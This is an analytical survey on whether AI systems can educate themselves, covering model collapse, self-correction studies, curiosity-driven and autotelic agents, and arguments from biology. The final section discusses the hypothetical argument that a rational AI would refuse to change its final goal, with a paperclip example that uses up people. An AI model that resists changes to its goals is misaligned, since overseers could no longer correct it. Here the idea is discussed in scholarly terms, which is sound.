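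$$Q_s = \alpha_s P + (1-\alpha_s)\,Q_{s-1}$$

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. After t rounds,

$$Q_t - P = (Q_0 - P)\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\alpha_s)$$

If the share of outside data is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on (α = 1/(s+1)), the fraction of the error that survives after t rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(t+1). The error therefore tends to zero even though the share of outside data does too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on (α = 1/(s+1)²), the surviving fraction is (t+2)/(2(t+1)). This is always above one half, so the model always keeps more than half of its original error.

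| Outside share in round s | Share in round 99 | Error left after 1 round | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/10 every time | 10% | 90% | 39% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(s+1) | 1% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(s+1)² | 0.01% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

Provided that no single round consists entirely of outside data, the error vanishes if the sum of the outside shares grows without limit and persists if it does not. The error therefore vanishes with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, but persists with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum never exceeds about 0.645. This is the paper's other correction, and it refutes Zenil's earlier claim, which Chen and colleagues repeat, that self-training degenerates whenever the outside share shrinks towards zero.

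Real training uses finite samples, and random sampling errors could outweigh a very small correction. Zenil and colleagues show that this does not happen if the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit. In their example, round 9 has 100 examples, about 10 of them from outside, and round 99 has 10,000, about 100 of them from outside. The outside share falls from 10 to 1 per cent while the number of outside examples rises tenfold.

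In this model, learning can correct a system but can at best make it match P, so a system grounded only in human writing would end up writing as people do, and no better. A proof checker, by contrast, may reject 999 of a system's 1,000 attempts, but training on the one that passes moves the system towards proofs that nobody has written. Zenil and colleagues agree that correction by checkers, experiments and physical constraints does not fit naturally into a formula about shares of data.

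### Experiments on closed loops

Shumailov and colleagues made this subject famous in 2024 with a paper in *Nature* on what happens when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the later models lose diversity and whole kinds of output disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Rare events disappear first because they are the most likely to be missing from the samples each new model trains on. Also in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues concluded that even a small fraction of synthetic data could cause a form of collapse in which adding more training data stops helping.

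Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the real data. In their procedure, each generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models produced. If every generation adds as much synthetic text as there was real text, the real share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but no real text is lost. Zenil and colleagues list this among several procedures that prevent or limit the damage. Other procedures correct the synthetic examples before training, or edit real text a few tokens at a time instead of generating new text. These findings do not contradict Shumailov's, because they concern different procedures. Developers also invest in synthetic text, as K2-Horizon's training data shows. Collapse is a real danger when models train only on the output of earlier models, but it does not happen in every procedure that uses synthetic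 data.

Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing a closed loop with an open one. A program saw eight digits produced by a hidden rule, chose a rule that fitted them, and then gathered more evidence over 14 rounds. In the closed version, the program's chosen rule generated each new digit. In the two open versions, the program received a digit of the true sequence from outside, either at a random position or at the position it was most uncertain about.

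| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules found, out of 48 | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 54% | 1 | 14.7 |
| True digits at random positions | 99% | 42 | 7.3 |
| True digits where the program was least certain | 100% | 48 | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that the program never found as 15 rounds.) The result is unsurprising, since two of the versions received true information and the other received none. More instructively, the program's current rule agreed perfectly with all the evidence it had accepted in all three versions, so this internal check could not distinguish the version that was learning nothing from the two that were learning. In the last row, the program chose which question to ask and learned faster as a result. This matters for self-education because the program needed an outside source only for the answers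 and could choose the questions itself.

A language model can also work in a closed loop without any training, by criticising and rewriting its own answer. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this on three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The test comprised 144 sequences of ten rounds each, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model had only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, it also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

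DeVilling measured how much the text changed between rounds, on a scale where 0 means identical. Without a check, the average change fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku and 37 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or dropped slightly. After the single check, the amount of change rose by 28 per cent, from 0.148 to 0.190.

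DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on self-correction, but the results support a weaker conclusion. A writer who has finished also stops making changes, so a decline in editing shows stagnation only when combined with the flat accuracy. Editing rose after the check, but DeVilling reports no matching gain in accuracy, so the study does not show that one check restored progress.

Other work that Chen and colleagues survey supports the main point better. Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. A study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs found that repeated revision improved fluency and style much more than faithfulness to the original. Self-criticism still helps somewhat when the task has explicit requirements that the model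 can check, such as a word limit. This fits the data-processing inequality, since rereading adds no information but can reveal what the model had overlooked. Across their survey, Chen and colleagues find that stronger evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, with formal verifiers ranking highest and a model's unaided judgment of itself ranking lowest.

### A test of 26 language models

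Some theorists think that next-token training already leads towards an ideal learner. In Wan and Mei (2025), *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, the ideal is a method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It gives every string x the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs p whose output on a universal computer U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each program counts twice as much as one that is one bit longer, so the method favours simple explanations. To predict the next symbol, it compares the weights of the possible continuations. No computer can calculate M exactly. But if ordinary training kept getting closer to M, more training would lead to an excellent general-purpose learner, and premise 3 would look much weaker.

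Zenil and colleagues tested how closely real language models resemble such a learner. They replaced the set of all programs with a list of 177,591 simple ones, each of which prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The simplest repeats a single digit and is weighted about 117,000 times as heavily as the most complex. If a predictor averages over a list in which one member has weight w, it can never fall more than log₂(1/w) bits behind that member on any sequence. Being one bit behind means having given the actual sequence half as much probability.

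The researchers used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code as a baseline. This rule predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and has no preference for simple programs. If the rule has a weight of one tenth in the average, it can never lead the average by more than 3.32 bits. The researchers then fed digits to 26 language models from five families, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the next digit. After 24 digits of its worst sequence, every model trailed the counting rule by more than 3.32 bits. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means that the model gave the actual sequence about a hundred billion times less probability than the counting rule did.

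Results were more mixed for sequences of 256 digits. The three models nearest the limit settled 7 to 13 bits behind, as an average might if it gave the counting rule a smaller weight. Three others kept falling further behind. Model size had no clear effect either. In a related measurement, larger models came closer to the ideal in one family but moved away from it in another, and much of the improvement in the first family disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit. Instruction tuning and training for reasoning made little difference in the two families where the researchers could compare.

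The test is good evidence against the claim that next-token training by itself produces Solomonoff's method, at least for models of this size. Its design leaves questions open because the researchers discarded any probability the models gave to outputs other than the three digits, which was up to 83 per cent in one case, and because the largest model had less than a tenth of K2-Horizon's parameters. Zenil and colleagues themselves describe the newest systems, naming Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models and as better candidates for this kind of induction.

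The test also has little bearing on self-education. It measures how a model assigns probabilities to strings of digits, not whether the model can improve itself or change its aims. Most people would probably do badly on it too, yet people educate themselves.

### Proofs about every possible learner

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim, to have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. This means that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. If the proof worked, it would rule out far more than self-directed learning.

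Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and its weak point. It begins with a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples of situations and human behaviour from a distribution D, and must find a program A of limited length such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}[A(s)\in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

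Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that would be human-like in that situation. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The program has to beat random choice by a margin ε, which may shrink as situations get larger, though not too fast. The claim is striking because this standard is very low. It implies that even slightly human-like behaviour would be out of reach.

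The proof then connects this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already know to be intractable. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, along with a guarantee that either a short program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. A machine that solved AI-by-Learning could also solve this problem, because one could give it the examples and check whether the program it found beat a coin toss. Since no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such machine can exist.

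Guerzhoy objects that the argument uses D in two senses. In the description of the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A machine might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the artificial examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. It would then not solve that problem, so there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that every learning method fails on some distributions, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

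To show that something must be wrong with the argument, he replaces human behaviour with image recognition. Every step of the proof still goes through, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, yet machines have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases that matter. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players make legal moves, for instance), and a method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure can succeed where a blind search would not.

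Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They do stress the condition that a computer must be able to sample D efficiently, which excludes some distributions. Guerzhoy answers that the condition still allows many distributions that no human would ever produce, such as those whose examples are scrambled by a cryptographic function.

He also considers a possible repair to the argument, which is that people can carry out algorithms, so records of human behaviour might contain some patterns that no method can learn. But people do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Leaving those steps out on purpose would make the problem hard but uninteresting, just as it is unsurprising that a machine cannot learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees.

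The journal that published the proof also published Guerzhoy's objection to it in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the episode to illustrate how stating sceptical arguments formally can expose their flaws. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable, but as things stand, the proof gives premise 3 no support. Even a repaired version would apply only to learning from recorded examples of human behaviour, not to a system that ran its own experiments.

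Zhang and colleagues prove a different limit. Improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every change a program might make to itself, whether the change is an improvement. Human engineers face the same limit and still improve their programs by testing particular changes on particular tasks. The limit therefore does not prevent a system from finding many good changes.

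They also suggest a threshold, borrowed from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below some critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones could build more complex machines. They propose that an AI system crosses the equivalent threshold when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They find no evidence that current language models can do this, but they present that as an assessment of today's designs, not a consequence of their theorem.

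### Working without people and working without outside evidence

The mathematical results that hold up under scrutiny concern closed loops, in which the data, the targets and the judgements all come from the model. Zenil and colleagues warn against concluding that a system would stagnate once people stopped supervising it, because a system can work without people and still receive constant correction from the world. Yang and colleagues use a definition of self-improvement that allows for such systems. People can also supervise every step of a system that receives no outside evidence.

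| | With outside evidence | Without outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People take part | Staff run a model's code and train on the programs that pass the tests | Staff approve each new model because its answers sound more confident |
| No people take part | AlphaZero, or an automated laboratory that learns from its measurements | A model trains on its own answers, graded by a copy of itself |

The results about self-copying and collapse apply to the right-hand column but have little bearing on the left-hand one, where a win at chess, a failed proof or a thermometer reading can contradict what the system predicts. Human writing is only one source of such correction, and often a poor one if it repeats what the model has already learned.

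Using a second model as judge may not be enough to move a system out of the right-hand column. In the digit test, Zenil and colleagues looked at the part of each model's behaviour that no mixture of the listed programs could explain. This part was more similar between models of the same family (correlation 0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). They chose this comparison after an earlier one had found no family effect, so the result is only a hint, but a judge from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

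Outside evidence is easy to arrange when the task is fixed, as in chess, where the rules do not change as the player improves. A self-educating system must also be able to revise the standard by which it judges itself, and so it can make success easier. It could pick experiments that its favourite theory is bound to pass, or leave a difficult requirement out of a specification. Zenil and colleagues accept that standards and instruments will have to change in open-ended research, but they ask that each revision remain open to some test that the system has not rewritten at the same time. The schoolchild met this condition when she changed her standard from explaining eruptions to predicting them, because her predictions could still be checked against what the volcano did.

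They argue that a closed loop lacks what they call symbolic model synthesis, which means constructing explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing predictions derived from them. A neural network of any design would count if it did this. They say their argument would be refuted by a system that only matches distributions, with no independent evaluation, yet achieves lasting, externally verified improvement across changing fields. Nobody has produced such a system. They do not derive a date from their argument.

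A defender of the argument can therefore keep premise 3 by taking "more of the same" to mean only further imitation of a fixed target. Experiments, proof checkers and measurements then count as other methods, which developers already use, so the argument depends on premise 4, the claim that no known method supplies what imitation lacks.

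## Whether a program can have learning goals of its own

Three decades of work on programs that choose what to practise poses a challenge to premise 4, the claim that no known method lets a system revise its own standard. Some of these programs choose from a list they are given, and others make up goals that nobody wrote down for them. Some biologists and philosophers object that such goals don't belong to the program, because only living things can have goals of their own.

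### Rewarding curiosity

The simplest kind of curious program has a model that predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. In a familiar room its predictions are accurate and the reward is close to zero, so it goes somewhere new, without anyone having to tell it which room to visit. There it makes mistakes and learns from them until the reward falls again, and then it moves on.

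This method fails when the agent meets something it can never learn to predict. It would watch a television showing random patterns indefinitely, because its prediction error would never fall. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel. Agents took much longer to learn their way through the maze when the television was there.

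Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who wrote about curiosity and boredom in machines in the early 1990s, proposed rewarding the improvement in a program's predictions instead of the error itself. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea for robots. Learning progress on an activity *i* is

$$P_i = e_i^{\text{before}} - e_i^{\text{after}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average errors before and after a spell of practice. Suppose an agent has just spent some time on each of three activities. Its error on noise stays at 0.90, its error on a new skill falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and its error on a skill it has already mastered stays at 0.05.

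| Activity | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0 |
| New skill | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Mastered skill | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error keeps going back to the noise forever, while one rewarded for learning progress practises the new skill. If its error on that skill then falls to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24, its reward shrinks to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. It gradually practises the skill less and moves on, at a time nobody planned.

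Learning progress is harder to measure than the example suggests. If the error on the noise happened to be 0.92 in one spell and 0.89 in the next, the apparent progress of 0.03 would exceed the 0.01 that remains on the skill. Averaging over longer spells makes such false readings less common but also makes the agent slower to notice real changes. The agent also has to keep returning to activities that once offered no progress, because some of them become learnable later, as running does once a robot can stand.

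Progress also doesn't make an activity worth learning. An agent could improve steadily for years at memorising random telephone numbers. The rule lets the program choose its tasks, which is the third rung on the ladder of what people hand over, but people still decided that it should look for progress.

### Agents that make up their own goals

A more ambitious design lets the agent set itself a goal and then learn to achieve it. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey this work and call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent generates both its own goals and the signals it learns from. An agent that pursues goals given to it from outside is not autotelic, even if it can pursue many of them.

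*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the agent's three parts. A goal sampler draws a goal at the start of each training episode, a policy selects actions given that goal, and a reward function scores the result against the goal. A robot arm with some coloured blocks might draw the goal "red block on top of blue block" and receive a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Training then adjusts the policy. If the sampler favours goals on which the agent is making progress, the agent moves from easy stacks to difficult ones.

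This arrangement gives the agent some control over evaluation, because the reward depends on which goal it drew. But people usually choose the form in which goals are expressed. A robot arm whose goals are block positions can decide to build a tower but not to warm the blocks. Partly for this reason, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) say the representation of goals is of "paramount importance" in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*. They propose studying autotelic agents in worlds made of text, where an agent can state its goals in words. They say a successful agent should ignore the random and unachievable parts of such a world and use each skill as a stepping stone to new ones. They expect it to progress to harder goals until it has mastered every achievable skill, so in a limited world it would eventually run out of things to learn.

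### A language model with no task

Language models seem well suited to this kind of work, since they can already express almost any goal in words. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (October 2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool gave Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, a working directory and left it to find its own tasks. The model acted as an agent that could run code and list, read and write files, including those of its own program.

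Before each run, the model had to generate a task. It could accept, change or replace a user's suggestion, and if there was none, it had to propose its own task. When the run ended, the software cleared the record of it, so only what the model had chosen to write in a long-term memory file carried over to the next. Its instructions were to be curious, explore its surroundings and record its progress. Short reminders before important steps kept it to the expected format.

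The model solved its chosen tasks very well, but the tasks were dull. Over repeated runs without human input, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that check for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the text such models learn from.

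Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The model never looked through its files unless the instructions encouraged exploration, and when they did, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Sometimes it failed to record in its memory that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and so set itself the same task in the next run. The model set itself the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. A user could steer it towards more novel tasks, but it did not write down the user's advice, so the improvement soon disappeared.

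The model also failed on questions about itself, apparently because it didn't connect the code it was reading with its own behaviour. When the researchers instead asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it searched the directory and found the right file.

Nachkov and colleagues think these weaknesses come from training, because developers train models to solve tasks and probably never to generate them. They suggest that reinforcement learning could teach exploration and memory management as it teaches mathematical reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also describe behaviors without counting how often they occurred, and a 4-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what much larger systems would do.

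Learning progress also couldn't work in this setup, because the model's parameters never changed and nothing measured whether one activity was teaching it more than another. The model could improve only through what it wrote in its notes. A fairer test of self-directed learning would train the model on the tasks it chose and show it which ones improved its performance.

### Finding a goal that someone else set

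ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests something like choosing a goal. It places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or what counts as winning. The agent has to work out the goal by trying actions and watching what happens. People can solve all the environments.

The best model at release scored 0.50 per cent, according to the Foundation's revised paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI, but the Foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score for comparisons with other models. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that performance depends heavily on what an agent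 keeps from earlier steps. Keeping information from earlier steps was also one of the weaknesses in the experiment with Qwen3-4B.

A self-educating system would need this ability to explore and form hypotheses, and models acquired much of it within six months. But each game has a goal set by its designers, and the score measures whether the agent achieves it. An agent that chose to catalogue the game's colours instead would score zero, however well it did so. High scores therefore show that a system can discover an unstated goal, but not that it can set its own.

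### The argument from living agency

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that even a much better version of the goal-choosing agent would not have goals of its own. Jaeger defends this view at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) and, with other co-authors, in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024). He still held it in July 2026, when he discussed on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026) how living things judge which problems are relevant to them.

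The argument has three premises.

1. Organisms have goals of their own because they maintain themselves.
2. Pursuing goals in the real world means finding new uses for things, and nobody can list those uses in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only within a space of possibilities that someone has defined in advance.

The argument's conclusion is that no algorithm can choose goals or exploit new opportunities as an organism does. Its first premise is about where goals come from, and the other two are about what a program can discover. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right, so each needs a separate answer.

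### Whether goals require self-maintenance

A living cell makes the proteins and fats it consists of. The proteins have to fold into shape, which they do only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell regulates that fluid by moving substances through its membrane, which is made of those same fats and proteins. Each process depends on the others, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. Jaeger calls such a system self-manufacturing and argues that its first goal is to keep going. Nobody gave the cell this goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, even though it has no mind or intentions.

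A program, by contrast, can sit on a disk for ten years and run as well as before, so it loses nothing by stopping. Jaeger and colleagues think motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, so a program has no reason to do anything until someone starts it.

The premise plausibly explains how goals first appeared in nature, but it is less clear that everything with goals must have acquired them the same way. A baby starts life with hunger, a dislike of pain and an interest in faces, none of which it chose. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium's responses as "evolved habits", formed by trial and error over many generations. Evolution fixed those habits before the bacterium existed, much as engineers fix a program's reward before it runs.

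Defenders can point out that evolution is not an agent with purposes, whereas an engineer is, so a goal the engineer intended belongs to the engineer. But suppose a hardware fault scrambles a program's reward rule, and the program then pursues something no person intended. Jaeger would hardly say that the fault had given the program goals of its own, because it still does not maintain itself. The premise therefore depends entirely on self-maintenance, and the absence of a human designer adds nothing to it.

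The argument that goals depend on the need to stay alive is weaker for the goals that matter to self-education. People learn watercolours or ancient Greek without living any longer for it, and some risk their lives to climb mountains. Even if every human goal grew out of the need to stay alive, people have some ability to develop goals that no longer serve it. A self-educating machine would need that ability, but it is not obvious why it would also need a metabolism.

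Another account leaves out metabolism. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, an article on recent AI agents, locates purpose in control loops that keep comparing what a system expects with what happens and adjusting the system to reduce the difference. On this account, a system has a goal only as long as the loop keeps working. An example from Roli and colleagues shows the danger of defining goals too broadly. In a San Francisco museum, a dot of red light moved along the wall and seemed to dodge visitors' hands at the last moment. Simple feedback controlled the dot, but people readily saw an intention to escape. If any feedback loop counts as having a goal, the dot has one, and knowing that a system has a goal tells us little about it.

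Jaeger and colleagues make a related criticism of theories in which organisms favour whatever reduces their prediction errors fastest, an idea very close to learning progress. They object that such theories assume the organism already has goals and do not explain where those goals came from. This is a fair criticism of an explanation of life, but a robot can follow learning progress whether or not anyone has explained the origin of goals, and its engineers can say where they got the rule.

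Jaeger also concedes two points that weaken the premise as an argument against self-educating AI. He allows that programs can select among tasks, and even among objective functions, without direct human intervention, though he calls this a limited form of autonomy because the program still acts for someone else. He also accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems, including ones whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. He maintains that any such simulation would be incomplete, and that true agency would require software able to make its own hardware. But a machine could choose what to study without reproducing everything a living cell can do.

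### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an engine block. It can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on its corners. They argue that this list has no definite end, because what a thing is good for depends on who is using it and what they want. One use also does not follow from another, so someone may know that the block can hold down papers and never think of cracking coconuts with it. Psychologists call such opportunities affordances, and Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that mathematicians cannot even treat them as a set.

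The third premise is that an algorithm needs the list. Roli and colleagues imagine a program that plans how to open a coconut. It can work out what to do if its programmers have recorded that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the programmers have more or less supplied the answer. Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which people can combine in a huge number of ways. Someone who also has tape and a cutter can make things that no catalogue of bricks describes.

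They don't think a body would help. A robot with a coconut and an engine block might knock them together by accident and crack the nut. But if the solution took several steps, the early ones would bring no visible benefit, so the robot couldn't tell that it was getting closer and could succeed only by luck.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that programs face an infinite regress. To search for a solution, a program needs a way to pick out the relevant features of the situation. Picking them out is itself a search, which needs its own limits, and so on. They argue that organisms avoid this regress because what matters to them depends on their goals, and their goals, actions and opportunities keep reshaping one another. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms do this.

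The objections to this part of the argument are stronger. A programmer can write a rule that generates goals without listing them. For example, a grammar with 20 verbs, 500 nouns and 50 prepositions can build phrases of the form "drop the bottle behind the stove". Those 570 words can produce 20 × 500 × 50 × 500, or 250 million, goals, most of which the programmer will never read. Many will be nonsense, but a program can try them and discard the ones on which it makes no progress.

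Roli and colleagues would call these goals mere recombinations, like new models built from the same bricks. Yet a space defined in advance may leave out very little. A black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 3,000 digits. They include rough pictures of cut-up Lego bricks and of tools that nobody has yet invented. The camera's designer fixed the space without foreseeing any of those tools. Human eyes also have a fixed number of light-sensitive cells, which their owner did not choose, and people still notice new things through them.

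An example from the defenders' own side shows how a fixed rule can make use of an opportunity that nobody foresaw. Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, describe robots sweeping a floor that has bumps near the charging sockets. One robot runs into something hard and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it reaches the sockets faster. If robots inherited such dents, they say, the dent would spread. But if engineers used a fixed rule that selected robots for reaching the sockets quickly, the rule would favour the dented robots even if the engineers didn't know that dents existed.

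Biological evolution is the largest example of this kind. It produced crows and chimpanzees that find new uses for objects, all under an unchanging standard. Roli and colleagues reply that evolution is not an algorithm and that organisms' own agency drives it. They cite Tierra and Avida, computer simulations of evolving programs. Avida's programs developed ways of feeding on one another, but Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity, and that Avida's creatures can use only the foods its programmers made edible. This is real evidence against those simulations but weaker evidence against all algorithms, since even a rich simulation is tiny and simple compared with a pond.

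The robot with the coconut would also depend less on luck if it had learned anything before. A robot that has broken plates on a stone floor has a reason to look for something hard. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robot hands and touch sensors, assumes that people can see what an object is good for without having used it that way, and that a machine should be able to compute the same insight from its memories. The review only proposes a design for such a robot, so it doesn't settle whether a machine can do this. Learning progress can also help with the missing intermediate rewards. An agent that has practised lifting, turning and dropping things for their own sake already knows the steps it needs, although it must still find the right combination.

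Experience could end the regress about relevance as well. A bacterium responds to some chemicals and not others without reasoning about which ones matter, because its ancestors' successes and failures shaped its responses. Similarly, a trained network can have habits of attention because training strengthened the ones that worked. These habits sometimes mislead the network, just as a bacterium can swim up a sugar gradient into danger.

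Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that, similarly, no formal model will ever capture everything an organism can do. But they say that the unprovable statements are "exceedingly rare in practice", and that anyone can extend a model to cover a behaviour it had missed. By this analogy, a program could do almost everything an organism does, and people could extend it as they found exceptions. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point against a related argument by Landgrebe and Smith. He finds that they show only that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

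The hardest problem for the argument is that no behaviour could count against it. If a program found a new use for an engine block, defenders could say that the use had been implicit in its data. They consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing, and answer that their theory explains more about life than its rivals do. It may, but a self-educating system is defined only by what it does, so a good enough imitation would qualify, whether or not biologists called it agency.

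Roli and colleagues' conclusion about the future is also narrower than their title suggests. They say that general intelligence is impossible within the present algorithmic approach, but they are open to other approaches, such as robots built from living cells. If their argument were sound, it would support premise 4 more strongly than any engineering difficulty could. It raises a good question about where a machine's goals would come from, but it doesn't show that a program cannot acquire new ones.

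### The outermost rule

Roli and colleagues have one more reply, which would apply to every method in this section. They argue that although a deep-learning system may find patterns nobody expected, its designers still chose what it should maximise, even when the measure isn't specific to any task. For example, the curious robot chose to practise standing because its designers had told it to practise whatever it was getting better at.

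This is correct, and adding a second rule that changes the first would not help, since every program has to start with some instructions. Nachkov and colleagues accept that there is "no absolute open-endedness", because every system is constrained by its architecture, objectives and environment.

But the same is true of people, who did not choose the brains they learn with, so the objection doesn't distinguish machines from people. Some outermost rules, however, leave far more than others for the learner's experience to decide. If two copies of a program have the rule to win at chess, and one is put in a workshop and the other in a kitchen, both will play chess or do nothing. If their rule is instead to practise whatever they are improving at fastest, one may take up carving and the other may learn to make sauces, and the person who wrote the rule could not have predicted which.

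Even so, neither copy could conclude that improvement was the wrong goal. A person who is still getting better at painting can stop because a friend is ill and needs her. A program with a single rule has no other concern that could outweigh its progress. Jaeger and colleagues describe how organisms set competing strategies against each other and shift their priorities as circumstances change. Engineers could give a program several drives and let it learn how to trade them off, and the trade-offs would then depend partly on its history. The drives themselves would still be fixed, as they largely are in a newborn baby.

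### Whether an AI could change its final goal

Some researchers think a highly rational AI would never give up the goal it started with, even if it could. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) calls this the finality argument and attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, among others. They say a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal, including changing that goal. For example, an AI that wants only to make paper clips might expect to make a million of them if it keeps this goal, but only five if it switches to collecting stamps. It judges both outcomes by the number of paper clips, so it keeps the goal.

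People change their deepest aims, but defenders of the finality argument say this is because human minds are disorganized. Evolution gave people a jumble of instincts, and society added more, so people act on different impulses at different times. They argue that a well-designed machine would have one clear goal and keep it. Bostrom answers the objection that this would be stupid by saying that what looks stubborn to us may look consistent to a machine.

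The finality argument is compatible with a great deal of self-education. An AI whose overriding goal was to understand the world could abandon subjects, drop methods and replace its standards for judging theories in order to understand the world better. But it could not decide that understanding mattered less than it had thought. The argument covers only changes that the agent makes on purpose. Further training can alter a network's goals without any decision by the network.

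Totschnig thinks the argument fails even for deliberate changes, because it separates an agent's goals from its understanding of the world. An agent has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation may change as it learns. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI with the goal of making paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it, so the bent pieces of wire it makes may no longer be paper clips. An AI that decided they were not would have a reason to stop well before that point.

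Totschnig thinks more precise instructions would not remove the problem. An engineer could specify the length of the wire in metres, but the definition of the metre refers to light, vacuum and seconds, which physicists define using theories that may turn out to be wrong. He asks us to imagine receiving an order today that mentions phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things. We would have to decide whether to follow the order's words or guess what its author would have wanted.

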